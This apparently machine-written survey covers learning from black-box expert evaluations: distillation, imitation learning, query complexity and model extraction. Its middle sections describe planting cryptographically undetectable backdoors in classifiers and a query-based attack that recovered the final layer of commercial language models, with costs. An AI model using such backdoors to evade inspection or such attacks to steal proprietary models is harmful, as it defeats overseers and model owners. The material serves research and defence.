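# Learning from a Black-Box Expert's Evaluations

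## What it means to learn from an expert's outputs

Learning from a black-box expert's evaluations means training a machine-learning model on the judgements of a stronger system whose inner workings are hidden. The expert may be a chess engine that gives a win percentage for each position, a language model accessed over the internet, or a human specialist. A developer sends the expert inputs, records its outputs, and trains a new model on the resulting pairs.

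The new model is the student. The stronger system is the evaluator when it scores or ranks situations, moves or answers, and the teacher when it supplies answers instead. A query is one input and the output the system returns for it. Black-box access means only being able to make queries, without seeing the system's parameters (the numbers set by training), its gradients (how its output would shift if those numbers changed) or its internal activations as it produces an answer.

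### Where the method comes from

Neural networks were learning from expert scores in the late 1980s. In *A 'Neural' Network that Learns to Play Backgammon*, Tesauro and Sejnowski trained networks on 3,202 positions in which Tesauro, a strong player, had scored some of the legal moves from −100 to +100. Their best network won nearly 60 per cent of its games against Gammontool, a commercial program.

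Today's vocabulary grew out of a different need, for models that are smaller and faster to run. Practitioners often get their best accuracy from an ensemble, a group of models whose predictions they average, but a large ensemble is slow and takes up a lot of memory. In 2006 Cristian Bucilă, Rich Caruana and Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil proposed model compression as a remedy. *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* (Ba and Caruana, 2013) describes the method as passing unlabelled data through the large model, collecting its scores, and training a small model on those scores instead of the original labels. The small networks had a thousand times fewer parameters than the ensembles and were often just as accurate.

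Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) developed the idea further in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* and called their version distillation. The word now covers any training of one model on another's outputs, whether those are probabilities, scores or text. They wrote that people tend to equate a model's knowledge with its parameter values, which makes it hard to see how that knowledge could move to a model with a different structure. They preferred to think of the knowledge as a "learned mapping from input vectors to output vectors". That mapping contains more than the top answer for each input. Given a picture of a BMW, an image classifier assigns a very small probability to "garbage truck", but a far smaller one to "carrot", and the student model can learn from the difference.

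Such probabilities are often too small to affect training, so Hinton and his co-authors softened them. A classifier computes a raw number z_i, called a logit, for each class i and converts the logits into probabilities with the softmax formula, q_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T). The temperature T is normally 1, and raising it flattens the distribution. On handwritten digits, their large network made 67 test errors and a small one made 146. The same small network made 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's outputs at a temperature of 20. The network that made 146 errors had none of the usual protections against overfitting, so the comparison somewhat overstates the method's benefit. In another run, they removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student still recognised 98.6 per cent of the 3s in the test set after they raised its bias towards that class by an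 amount tuned on the same test set. It had learned about 3s from the probabilities that the teacher gave to "3" for images of other digits.

### The ladder of access

Developers can see more of some systems than of others, and one example can illustrate the range. Suppose a game position has three legal moves, A, B and C, and an evaluator gives them win chances of 62, 60 and 5 per cent.

| What the developer can see | What that yields for this position |
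|---|---|
| Parameters | The evaluator itself, ready to run or take apart |
| Output probabilities | A 55%, B 45%, C 0.2% |
| Numerical scores | A 62, B 60, C 5 |
| Ranking | A, then B, then C |
| Chosen action | A |
| Text | A sentence recommending A, perhaps with a reason |

The probabilities here come from applying the softmax formula to the three scores with a temperature of 10 points. A different temperature would give different probabilities.

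An expert's scores determine its ranking of the actions, and the ranking determines its choice, but neither step can be reversed. Someone who sees only that the expert chose A can't tell whether B scored nearly as high.

The other outputs on the ladder are harder to rank. Probabilities preserve the differences between logits but not their absolute level. Ba and Caruana point out that logits of 10, 20 and 30 give exactly the same probabilities as −10, 0 and 10. Text can carry less or more information than a bare choice, depending on whether it includes reasons. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe distillation from text alone as generally less effective than distillation from a teacher's full probabilities. Their own method, *GrayKD*, feeds the teacher's written rationales into the student to make up some of the difference. They call distillation from probabilities "white-box", but under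 the definition given above, an interface that returned only probabilities would still be black-box.

A human expert's scores may not be better to learn from than the expert's preferences. In *Connectionist Learning of Expert Preferences by Comparison Training*, Tesauro argued that experts in many fields do not think in absolute scores, and trained a backgammon network on pairs of positions, using the expert's preference as the correct answer. On the largest and hardest class of positions, the network agreed with the expert 65 per cent of the time, against 58 per cent for a network that scored individual moves. Both networks learned from the same recorded games, and they differed in input coding as well as training method, so the result is stronger evidence for training on comparisons than against using human scores.

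Scores come in two kinds. A state-value, V(s), is the expected outcome when a particular player continues from situation s. An action-value, Q(s, a), is the expected outcome when a particular player continues after action a is taken in situation s. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) collected both from the chess engine Stockfish 16 in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. Stockfish's scores are in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn), and the paper converts them to win percentages with the formula 100 / (1 + exp(−0.00368208 × centipawns)). By that formula, moves A and B correspond to leads of about 1.3 and 1.1 pawns, and move C to a deficit of eight.

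A student can play using either kind of score. If it predicts action-values, it scores every legal move and picks the highest-scoring one. If it predicts state-values, it scores the position after each legal move and picks the move that leads to the worst position for the opponent.

### What a best-move label hides

Behavioural cloning is supervised training to predict the action the expert chose, with no information about the alternatives. *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* (Bain and Sammut, 2001) describes a version in which a program produces a control strategy from the logged data of skilled human operators.

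In the three-move position, a cloned student receives only the label A. The usual training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the student gives to A. A student that puts 90 per cent on A and the rest on B therefore has a loss of about 0.105, and so does a student that puts the rest on C. But playing B lowers the win chance by 2 points and playing C lowers it by 57, so if both students choose moves according to their probabilities, the first gives up 0.2 points on average and the second gives up 5.7.

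*Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) gives the example of a student learning to drive near the edge of a cliff, whose training counts every disagreement with the expert driver equally. The student may learn to drive off the cliff, because after that the expert's choice (keep going straight) is very easy to predict. Ross and Bagnell suggest that even a crude estimate of how bad the consequences of each action will be may prevent this.

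*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) compared learning only an expert's chosen move with learning how the expert weighed the alternatives. The game was Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board, and the expert was a search program that runs 10,000 simulated games before each move and plays the move it has explored most. One network learned to predict the chosen move. Another learned the share of simulations that went to each move, so that a near-tie in the search remained a near-tie in the training data. The two networks failed to predict the expert's move almost equally often, 47.0 per cent of the time for the first and 47.7 for the second. Yet the second was the stronger player by 50 Elo points, give or take 13, and a 50-point lead means an expected score of about 57 per cent. Shares of simulations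 are not win chances, but training on them also penalises errors by degree. In chess, Ruoss and colleagues also found that networks trained to predict the value of each move played better than networks trained to copy the expert's choice, apparently largely because scoring every move produces far more training data.

Scores also have a weakness, because by definition they depend on a particular player continuing. Ross and Bagnell imagine an expert who takes a short road with a cliff on either side. The expert's values favour that road, but a student that cannot drive it will fall, even though a longer, safer road was open. Similarly, if the 62 per cent for move A depends on a follow-up that only the evaluator can find, a weaker student would do better with B.

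### Three things that "copying" can mean

A developer may want the student to copy the expert's parameters, reproduce its input-output behaviour, or match its performance on a task. People confuse these goals, and success at one is weak evidence of success at another. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) separates them most clearly, in a study of how an outsider could steal a model through its query interface.

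A learner cannot, in general, recover an expert's parameters from its outputs alone. In one common kind of network, each unit outputs its weighted input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying the weights and bias going into one unit by a positive number c, and dividing the weights coming out of it by c, does not change what the network computes. Neither does reordering the units within a layer. At most, a learner could use queries to identify a family of networks that produce the same outputs.

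Functional equivalence is the strict standard for matching an expert's behaviour, and requires the student to give the same output as the expert on every possible input. Fidelity is a looser measure of how often the two agree on inputs from a chosen distribution, such as ordinary photographs or positions from real games.

Task performance measures only whether the student gets the right answer. It is the easiest of these targets, and it conflicts with fidelity wherever the expert is wrong. For example, if the expert mistakenly rates a losing move as best, a faithful student plays it, while an accurate one avoids it.

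Experiments show that students that copy their teacher more closely are not always more accurate. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) distilled image classifiers into students of the same design, which could in principle have matched their teachers perfectly. With a small network and simple digit images, agreement between student and teacher passed 99 per cent. With a larger network and a harder set of photographs, agreement stayed far below that, and students that matched the teacher more closely were less accurate on new images. A student can be more accurate than its teacher only if it differs from it. When the teacher was an ensemble of three networks, which was much more accurate than the student, closer matching went with slightly higher accuracy. Stanton and colleagues attributed the poor matching mainly to the difficulty of optimisation,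 since the students did not fully agree with their teachers even on the training data.

A student can also agree with its teacher often because both are usually right. Two classifiers that are right 95 and 75 per cent of the time must agree on at least 70 per cent of inputs, even if neither helped train the other. Stanton and colleagues therefore compared each student with a second one that had learned from an unrelated teacher. If both students agree with the original teacher equally often, the agreement reflects general competence.

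### The case for treating the expert as an oracle

Learning from an expert's outputs is often the only option, as when the owner of a commercial language model offers text through an interface and keeps everything else private. It can also be useful when the expert's internals are accessible, because many experts have no parameters worth copying. Much of Stockfish's strength comes from searching through future moves, and the Hex expert had no trained network. An ensemble has parameters, but people compress it to get rid of most of them.

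Human experts are the extreme case of a black box. Michie and Camacho (1994), in *Building symbolic representations of intuitive real-time skills from performance data*, observed that people with real-time control skills, such as flying, usually cannot explain them. Given enough samples of how an expert responded to different situations, learning programs could still construct rules that behaved similarly. But Bain and Sammut report that early clones were brittle and difficult to understand.

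A student that learns from an expert's outputs can also have a different design from the expert. Ba and Caruana trained networks with a single wide hidden layer to imitate an ensemble of nine deep networks on a speech-recognition task. Their largest shallow network had an error rate of 23.6 per cent when trained on the original labels. A shallow network of the same width trained on the ensemble's outputs had an error rate of 20.0 per cent, close to the 19.5 per cent of a single deep convolutional network but above the ensemble's 18.5 per cent. The shallow design could therefore represent a better function than ordinary training had found.

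What a student learns also depends on which questions the expert answers. *Global overview of Imitation Learning* (Attia and Dayan, 2018) distinguishes a passive setting, in which the learner gets a fixed set of demonstrations, from an active one, in which it can ask the expert what to do in a given situation. The difference matters because natural data cover situations unevenly. Tesauro and Sejnowski found that positions from actual play illustrated some principles of backgammon repeatedly and others rarely. Their network overlearned the common principles and missed the rare ones until they designed the collection of positions deliberately. A developer who can query an evaluator freely can ask about rare positions, or about those where the student keeps making mistakes.

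### What outputs may leave out

An expert's output may not show how the expert produced it, and more information can be lost when a developer turns outputs into training labels. This happened in chess. When Stockfish finds a forced mate, it reports the number of moves to mate instead of a centipawn score, and Ruoss and colleagues recorded all such cases as a win chance of 100 per cent. Their labels therefore did not distinguish a mate in three from a mate in five. In overwhelmingly won positions, the student model sometimes switched between winning plans and could end up drawing or even losing. To prevent this, they used Stockfish to choose the move whenever the top five candidates all scored above 99 per cent.

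With language models, the concern is whether the student learns the teacher's reasoning. Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, distilled models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on 19 tasks. The smallest gained up to about 10 per cent on average, but in mathematics a student's performance had no statistically significant relation to how often it agreed with its teacher. Students that did well did not always reproduce the teacher's steps. That last finding is limited evidence, because the study measured similarity of reasoning by the overlap of words and phrases, and the same proof can be written in very different words. Still, the results don't support the assumption that a student with the right answers has learned the teacher's way of reaching them.

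How much this matters depends on what the student is for. A developer who wants good moves or correct answers can test for those directly and may not care how the expert arrived at them. The objection matters more to someone who wants to study the student in order to understand the expert, or who expects the student to inherit untested properties, such as robustness or reliable estimates of its own uncertainty. More queries only partly solve the problem. Whether enough of them would determine the expert's function is a question for proofs, but even if they would, they cannot recover distinctions that the outputs leave out. In the three-move position, an evaluator that returns only its best move will return A however often it is queried, and will never show that B was close and C was hopeless.

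## Proofs about what queries can and cannot reveal

How much a learner can find out by querying an evaluator depends on what the learner already knows about the evaluator's form. The easiest case is an evaluator that scores each situation by a weighted sum of features plus a constant. With two features, the score is f(x₁, x₂) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, and the learner knows everything except w₁, w₂ and b. It queries (0, 0) and gets 3, so b = 3. It queries (1, 0) and gets 5, so w₁ = 2. It queries (0, 1) and gets 2, so w₂ = −1. It can then calculate every score without further queries. For (10, 4), the score is 20 − 4 + 3 = 19.

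With d features, the same procedure takes d + 1 queries. Fewer can't be enough, because there are d + 1 unknowns and each query supplies one equation. Some sets of d + 1 queries aren't enough either. Queries at (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2) would have returned 3, 4 and 5, which imply that w₁ + w₂ = 1 but don't determine either weight.

These results assume realizability, meaning that the learner's model class contains the evaluator. Suppose the evaluator computes 3 + 2x₁ − x₂ + 5x₁x₂. It gives the same answers as the linear function 3 + 2x₁ − x₂ at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), but it scores (10, 4) at 219 instead of 19. A query at (1, 1) would expose the error, since the evaluator would return 9 and the linear function gives 4. But some other nonlinear function would match the linear one at all four points, and no finite list of queries can rule out every alternative unless the learner restricts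 the alternatives in advance.

### One secret input

Suppose an evaluator reads a string of n bits and behaves normally on every string except one. A learner can find the exception only by trying strings, and each normal answer eliminates just one. With 64 bits there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ strings, so at a million queries a second the search could take more than 580,000 years.

*Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) proved that no method does better in the worst case than trying the strings one by one. In the proof, an opponent who has not yet chosen the secret string answers "normal" to every query while at least two strings remain untried. Each answer is consistent with the secret being any of the remaining strings, so every method needs 2ⁿ − 1 queries in the worst case. A learner that doesn't know whether there is an exception needs one more.

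Angluin's paper compares several kinds of question, and black-box access allows only the most basic, a question about a single input. A more powerful question is whether a proposed set of strings contains every abnormal one, and the answer includes a counterexample if it does not. Asking this about one wrong guess would expose the secret. Angluin also considered asking whether a whole hypothesis is correct, but doubted that a human expert could answer reliably and suggested random testing instead. A student that disagrees with the evaluator on more than a fraction ε of inputs passes m random tests with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ. A student with an error rate above 1 per cent therefore has less than a 1 per cent chance of passing 459 tests.

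The evaluator with a secret input is easy to learn by this approximate standard. Either the secret string comes up often enough for the learner to see it, or it is so rare that ignoring it causes almost no error. Angluin showed that the number of random examples needed grows only in proportion to n. A learner can therefore achieve high fidelity with few examples even when functional equivalence is impractical. However, the guarantee covers only the distribution that the tests came from, and a learner that acts on its own predictions may change which situations it encounters.

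### Evaluators that no efficient learner can predict

Cryptography provides evaluators that no efficient algorithm can learn, even approximately. A pseudorandom function uses a secret key to turn inputs into outputs. It is quick to compute, but no efficient algorithm without the key can tell it from a completely random function, even by choosing its own queries. An efficient learner that could predict the function's outputs on new inputs could tell the two apart, so no such learner exists. The survey *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) credits this observation to Leslie Valiant.

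The obstacle here is computation. A few hundred one-bit answers normally contain enough information to identify a 128-bit key, but the learner has no efficient way to find the one key among 2¹²⁸ that fits them.

Such functions can be fairly simple. The survey describes a proof by Naor and Reingold that circuits with only five layers of majority gates can compute them, provided that certain large numbers are hard to factor. *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (2022) extends the argument to ReLU networks, whose units output zero unless their weighted input is positive. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, some ReLU networks of depth six are hard to learn even from queries.

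In the late 1980s, Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant showed that learning Boolean formulas or finite automata (simple machines that read a string one symbol at a time) from random examples alone would be as hard as problems such as factoring. But when the learner can choose its queries, Angluin's methods learn automata efficiently by combining questions about single strings with tests of whole hypotheses. Pseudorandom functions remain hard to learn even with chosen queries. These hardness proofs concern evaluators designed to be unlearnable, and they don't show that ordinary training produces anything similar.

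### Backdoors that queries cannot find

A dishonest supplier could also exploit the fact that testing a model doesn't give certainty about it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company adds a hidden check that relies on digital signatures, which are produced with a secret key and verified with a public one. The classifier treats a few unimportant digits of each application as a possible signature on the rest, and reverses its decision if the signature is valid.

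Goldwasser and her co-authors proved that any classifier can be altered so that anyone with a secret key can make a small change to an application and get it approved. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert), as does most of modern cryptography.

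A student trained on the altered classifier's answers would almost certainly not learn the backdoor, because none of its training queries would trigger it. The student would pass every feasible test of fidelity without being functionally equivalent to its teacher.

Queries can sometimes neutralise a backdoor that they can't detect. The bank could make several copies of each application, add random noise to each copy, and average the classifier's answers. This defeats any backdoor that relies on changes much smaller than the noise. To prove this, Goldwasser and colleagues assume that the correct answers vary smoothly from one input to the next. The bank also needs to know how large the attacker's changes can be, and adding more noise makes the answers less accurate.

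### Parameters that no query can determine

Even unlimited queries cannot reveal how a unit's weights are scaled or how the units are ordered, the two freedoms already described. To see why scaling stays hidden, suppose a ReLU unit computes max(0, 2x − 4) and the network multiplies the result by 3. At x = 5, the unit contributes 3 × 6 = 18. If we multiply the incoming weight and bias by 10 and divide the outgoing weight by 10, the unit computes max(0, 20x − 40), the outgoing weight is 0.3, and the contribution at x = 5 is still 0.3 × 60 = 18. The two versions contribute the same amount for every other x too.

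A layer of 256 units can be ordered in more than 10⁵⁰⁶ ways, and a learner that only needs to reproduce the network's behaviour can use any of them. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, handle both scaling and reordering by convention. They scale every unit's incoming weights to length one and treat reordered networks as the same.

### Reconstructing ReLU networks

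Apart from these freedoms, queries can reveal a lot about a ReLU network. Its output is made up of straight pieces that meet where a unit switches on or off. In the example above, the output is flat below x = 2 and has a slope of 6 above it. A learner that finds the bend knows that the threshold is 2 and that the incoming and outgoing weights multiply to 6. The only thing it can't learn from queries is how that product is split between the two weights.

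With many inputs, the bend becomes a surface. The change in slope across this surface, measured in each input direction, gives the unit's incoming weights up to a common factor. The factor's sign is harder to find, because max(0, z) and max(0, −z) bend in the same place and differ only by the linear function z. Once the learner has recovered the first layer, it can calculate that layer's outputs and use them to recover the next layer.

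Procedures of this general kind provably succeed on shallow networks. *An Exact Poly-Time Membership-Queries Algorithm for Extracting a Three-Layer ReLU Network* (Daniely and Granot, 2021) gives an efficient algorithm for networks with one hidden layer and for many with two. It assumes that the weights are in "general position", which excludes unlucky coincidences. *Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries* (2021) drops that assumption but guarantees only a small average error on normally distributed inputs. These results are compatible with the hardness proofs, which rely on deeper networks and specially designed weights.

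Theorists have since proved results for deeper networks by restricting them in other ways. *Beyond Overparameterization* (2026) proves that queries are enough to learn a class of multi-layer networks whose units compute powers of their inputs. For any fixed depth, the number of queries is polynomial in the width, but the exponent grows with the square of the depth.

Cryptographers have gone further in practice. The best attack in 2020 needed a polynomial number of queries but exponential computing time. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) reduced the computing time to polynomial and demonstrated its techniques on an image classifier with eight hidden layers and about 1.2 million parameters. *Navigating the Deep* (2025) found that the approach behind this line of attacks could not recover weights beyond the third hidden layer, which makes the 2023 demonstration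 weaker evidence than it looks. It then corrected the problem and extracted deeper networks from start to finish. The main remaining limit is the rounding of numbers.

Several stages of the experiments in *Extraction meets Distillation* (2026) used gradients, hidden activations or the true weights of earlier layers. A black-box learner could see none of these, so the paper calls its results "assisted" extraction.

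Reconstruction is harder when the network returns only its chosen label. The learner must look for bends in the boundary between two labels, and some units may never produce one. If every input in the example above were greater than 2, the unit would always be active and its bend would never appear. Ito and colleagues found that some units in trained networks are almost always active, and that the number of queries needed to switch them off grows exponentially with depth. A previous attack relied on the assumption that a polynomial number would be enough. Their method infers the combined effect of such units from the next layer. The resulting network may have different parameters, but its outputs match the original's except in the very rare cases where one of those units switches off.

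### Attention

Language models also contain attention heads, which assign a weight to each token (a word or part of a word) in the input. In the simplest version, each token is a list of d numbers. A matrix W determines each token's weight, a vector v determines what each token contributes, and the output is the weighted average of the contributions.

*Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues, 2026) shows that d² + d queries are enough to recover both W and v, unless v is zero. The learner first sends inputs of one token. That token gets all the attention, so the output is a plain weighted sum, and d queries reveal v, as with a linear evaluator. The learner then sends pairs of tokens. Since it knows what each token contributes, it can work out from the output how the head divided its attention between them. Inverting the softmax turns that division into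 a linear equation in the entries of W, and d² such equations determine W.

Learning several heads is harder because the learner sees only the sum of their outputs. If two heads have the same W, the output depends only on the sum of their v vectors, so no query can tell the heads apart. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries*, merge such heads and recover everything else with exactly 4Hd² − 2H + 1 queries, where H is the number of heads left after merging. For 8 heads and 64-number tokens, that is 131,057 queries. Even then, the learner recovers W but not the two matrices that the model multiplies to form it.

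Both proofs deal with a single layer and let the learner submit any list of numbers as a token. Kim and Kim's exact result also requires perfectly precise outputs. Commercial language models have many layers, accept only tokens from a fixed vocabulary and round their outputs.

### The final layer of a commercial model

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) nevertheless recovered one layer of several commercial models. In its last step, a language model multiplies a list of h internal numbers, called the hidden state, by a matrix W to produce one logit for each of the l tokens in its vocabulary. The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden state. In LLaMA 7B, an open model they tested the method on, h is 4,096 and l is 32,000.

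For example, suppose a toy model has three tokens, a hidden state of one number, and the column (2, −1, 3) as W. A prompt with hidden state 1 produces the logits (2, −1, 3), and one with hidden state 2 produces (4, −2, 6). Each answer contains three numbers, but all the answers lie on a single line, from which the learner can infer that h = 1. The direction of the line gives the proportions of W. The learner can't determine the scale of W, because the column (4, −2, 6) with hidden states half as large would produce the same logits.

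In the general case, the learner sends more than h prompts and puts the resulting logits side by side in a matrix Q. Q equals W × H, where each column of H is a hidden state. The rank of Q, meaning the number of independent directions among its columns, can't exceed h, and it equals h if W and H both have rank h. Rounding errors add many tiny directions, so the learner uses a singular value decomposition to sort the directions by size and counts those before a sharp drop. The same calculation yields W × G, where G is an unknown h × h matrix that corresponds to the unknown scale in the toy model.

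The assumption about rank can fail. GPT-2 Small has a hidden state of 768 numbers, but the method returned 757 because the hidden states effectively filled only that many dimensions. The learner also needs the full set of logits, which no commercial interface provided. OpenAI's interface returned the log-probabilities of the top five tokens and let users raise the logits of chosen tokens. Carlini and colleagues could reconstruct all the logits, up to a shared constant, by pushing four tokens at a time into the top five.

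For OpenAI's ada model, finding the hidden size (1,024) cost about $1 and recovering the matrix about $4. For babbage, with a hidden size of 2,048, the costs were $2 and $12. OpenAI confirmed the sizes, and the recovered matrices matched the real ones almost exactly once the researchers allowed for G. The researchers also found the hidden size of two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo, for $200 and $800. They did not recover those models' matrices, which they estimated would cost $2,000 and $8,000.

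The attack did not reveal G or any layer below the last. In LLaMA 7B, the final matrix holds about 131 million parameters, less than 2 per cent of the total. Carlini and his co-authors saw no obvious way to reach the next layer. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive.

Learning G beyond this point quickly becomes expensive. Most language models scale the hidden state to a fixed length before the last step, which places the hidden states on a sphere and the logits on a stretched sphere, or ellipsoid. A learner that could fit the ellipsoid would know G up to a rotation. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) estimates that, at OpenAI's September 2025 prices, the necessary queries would cost about $1,000 for the small babbage-002 model, $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo and over $16 million for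 a model with 70 billion parameters. Fitting time grows with the sixth power of the hidden size, so doubling the size multiplies the time by 64. For the largest of these models, the extrapolated fitting time is thousands of years, though a faster algorithm may exist.

No algorithm could recover the last rotation, because rotating every hidden state and applying the reverse rotation to W leaves all the logits unchanged (Khilar, 2026, *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*). Khilar also built a toy model to study what queries could reveal about the layer below. Its inputs used only 8 of 64 available dimensions, so the weights for the other 56 could change without affecting any output. Those weights made up 1,792 of the 2,048 parameters in one matrix, or 87.5 per cent. That proportion follows from the toy model's design and is not an estimate for real models, for which nobody has proved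 a comparable limit.

A learner may be able to copy a model's behaviour without recovering its parameters. Golowich, Liu and Shetty's *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) considers a table of the model's logits, with a row for every possible prompt and a column for every possible pair of continuation and next token. If a low-rank table approximates this one well enough, an efficient algorithm can use logit queries to build a model that generates text with nearly the same probabilities. Random samples of text would not be enough, because even a rank-2 table can encode a problem that researchers believe is intractable from samples.

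Real models only partly fit the assumption. The theorem requires the approximation error to fall as a high power of the rank, but Golowich and colleagues found that in OLMo2-1b, a small open model, it fell roughly as the rank to the power −0.1. At that rate, halving the error requires a rank about a thousand times higher. A simplified version of their algorithm still learned, from a model trained on children's stories, to produce short, mostly readable sentences.

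### What access to the internals would add

If an evaluator stores its secret input in plain form, someone who can read its parameters may find that input in moments, while someone who can only query the evaluator could need 2ⁿ queries. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (Boix-Adserà, 2024) develops a general theory of this advantage by comparing two learners that both receive random inputs. One also gets the evaluator's label for each input, while the other gets the evaluator itself, including its weights. The learner with the weights can compute the labels, so it can always do at least as well.

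Boix-Adserà's main example is extracting an explicit decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests leading to an answer, from a neural network that has learned it implicitly. For a tree of size s with d inputs, the best earlier algorithm used queries and took time of about d² × s^O(log log s) on uniformly random inputs, which grows slightly faster than any polynomial in s. An algorithm that can read the network's internal activations needs only polynomial time, though a better query algorithm could narrow this gap. The algorithm checks whether a weighted sum of the activations reproduces the result of each partial path through the tree, so it relies on the network representing those results in this way. In experiments, Boix-Adserà extracted trees from networks trained to compute them.

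Internal access can also reduce the amount of data needed. Suppose that some student in the chosen class can match each possible evaluator as closely as desired. Boix-Adserà proved that a learner with the evaluator's weights then needs a number of random inputs proportional to log(1/δ)/ε, where ε is the acceptable error rate and δ the acceptable chance of failure. This number doesn't depend on how large or complex the classes of evaluators and students are, because the learner only has to learn which inputs are common. The proof does not supply an efficient algorithm. Comparing this learner with one that has a fixed set of labels also somewhat overstates the advantage of internal access, since a black-box learner with unlimited queries can label as many inputs as it likes.

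Reading the weights does not always reveal what queries miss, either. Someone who inspected the bank's loan classifier might notice the part that checks signatures, but Goldwasser and her co-authors also designed a backdoor to escape such inspection. It applies to a type of network whose first layer consists of random numbers, and the attacker changes only how those numbers are generated. If certain lattice problems are hard, no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored network from an untampered one, even with all the weights and the training data. Their proof covers networks with one hidden layer, and they left open whether such a backdoor would survive further training.

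## Proofs about acting on an expert's evaluations

A student can agree with its expert on almost every test question and still do badly once it starts to act. The test questions usually come from situations the expert faced. But when a student drives a car or plays a game, its own actions largely determine what happens next, and one mistake can put it in a situation the expert never faced. It has no training examples there, so it is more likely to make another mistake.

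### How errors accumulate

Suppose a student writes a string of bits, working out each from the one before. When it always sees the correct previous bit, it gets 1 per cent wrong. When it must use its own previous bit, an error makes all the later bits wrong until another error reverses it. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, quote Kääriäinen's formula for the expected number of mistakes in the second case: T/2 + 1/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)) / (4ε), where T is the length of the string and ε is the error rate in the first case. For 100 bits, this student would make about 29 mistakes on average, compared with one if it always saw the correct previous bit.

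For a given error rate, the loss from the student's mistakes grows, in the worst case, with the square of the task's length. Suppose that a task has T steps, each with a loss between 0 and 1, and that the student disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε of the situations the expert meets. The student has T chances to make its first mistake, and a mistake can spoil up to T steps, so the student's expected total loss can exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε.

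### Asking the expert about the student's own situations

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The developer first records the expert performing the task and trains a student to copy it. The student then performs the task, and the expert states what it would have done in each situation the student reached. The developer adds these answers to the data, trains a new student on all of it, and repeats. In the early rounds the expert can make some of the decisions, because a poor student may spend its time in situations that a better one would never reach.

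One test of DAgger used Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track from which the kart can fall. A human driver was the expert, and the student calculated its steering as a weighted sum of the colours in a 25 × 19 pixel image. Recording more of the human's laps did not reduce the student's falls, because the laps were very similar and taught it little about recovering from mistakes. With DAgger, the student stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each.

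In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. It always jumped over obstacles from some distance away, so a student that learned only from the expert's games often got stuck when it ended up right beside one. Students trained with DAgger also got stuck at first, but they were then trained on the action the expert would take there.

DAgger's guarantee is

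J(student) ≤ J(expert) + uTε_N + O(1),

where J is the expected total cost of a run and O(1) is a constant that does not grow with T. The number u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. ε_N is the average error of the best student in the model class on all the situations collected over N rounds. If T = 100, u = 3 and the error is 1 per cent, the middle term is 3, whereas T²ε is 100.

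That comparison overstates DAgger's advantage, because the two error rates are measured over different situations. A student may find it harder to copy the expert in situations its own actions lead to than in those the expert's actions lead to. Also, if one mistake ruins the rest of the run even when the expert takes over, u can be as large as T, and DAgger's guarantee is then no better than the one for simple copying.

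### AggreVaTe

DAgger counts every disagreement with the expert equally, which is why Ross and Bagnell worried that it might teach a student to drive off a cliff. Their alternative, AggreVaTe (Aggregate Values to Imitate), also records what each action costs. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. The expert's cost-to-go, Q*(s, a), is the action-value of the expert's policy expressed as a cost, so lower is better. Each round of AggreVaTe works as follows:

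1. Choose a random time t and run the current student until then.
2. Interrupt the student in the situation s it has reached, and try an action a.
3. Let the expert finish the run, and add up the costs from time t onwards.
4. Save the situation, the time, the action and the cost as one training example.
5. After enough runs, train a new student on the examples from every round so far, with the aim of choosing actions with a low cost-to-go.

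For the last step, a developer can train a model to predict each action's cost and have the student take the action with the lowest predicted cost.

AggreVaTe may get only one example from a whole run, while DAgger gets an answer from the expert for every step. Ross and Bagnell suggest training with DAgger first, then refining the result with AggreVaTe. AggreVaTe takes much less work when the expert can estimate the cost-to-go directly. A chess engine, for instance, can score every legal move without playing the game to the end.

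### What the guarantee contains

AggreVaTe combines the situations the student reaches with the expert's costs because together they account for the student's total shortfall. For example, suppose a task has three decisions and the expert completes it at a cost of 10. The cost is 12 if the student makes the first decision and the expert makes the other two, still 12 if the student makes the first two, and 17 if the student makes all three. The student's shortfall of 7 is the sum of 2, 0 and 5, which are the extra costs of its three decisions, each made in a situation the student reached and measured as if the expert took over afterwards.

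The same sum works for any number of steps, and it is the basis of Ross and Bagnell's Theorem 2.1. After N rounds, the best student found satisfies

J(student) ≤ J(expert) + T(ε_class + ε_regret) + O(Q_max T log T / (αN)).

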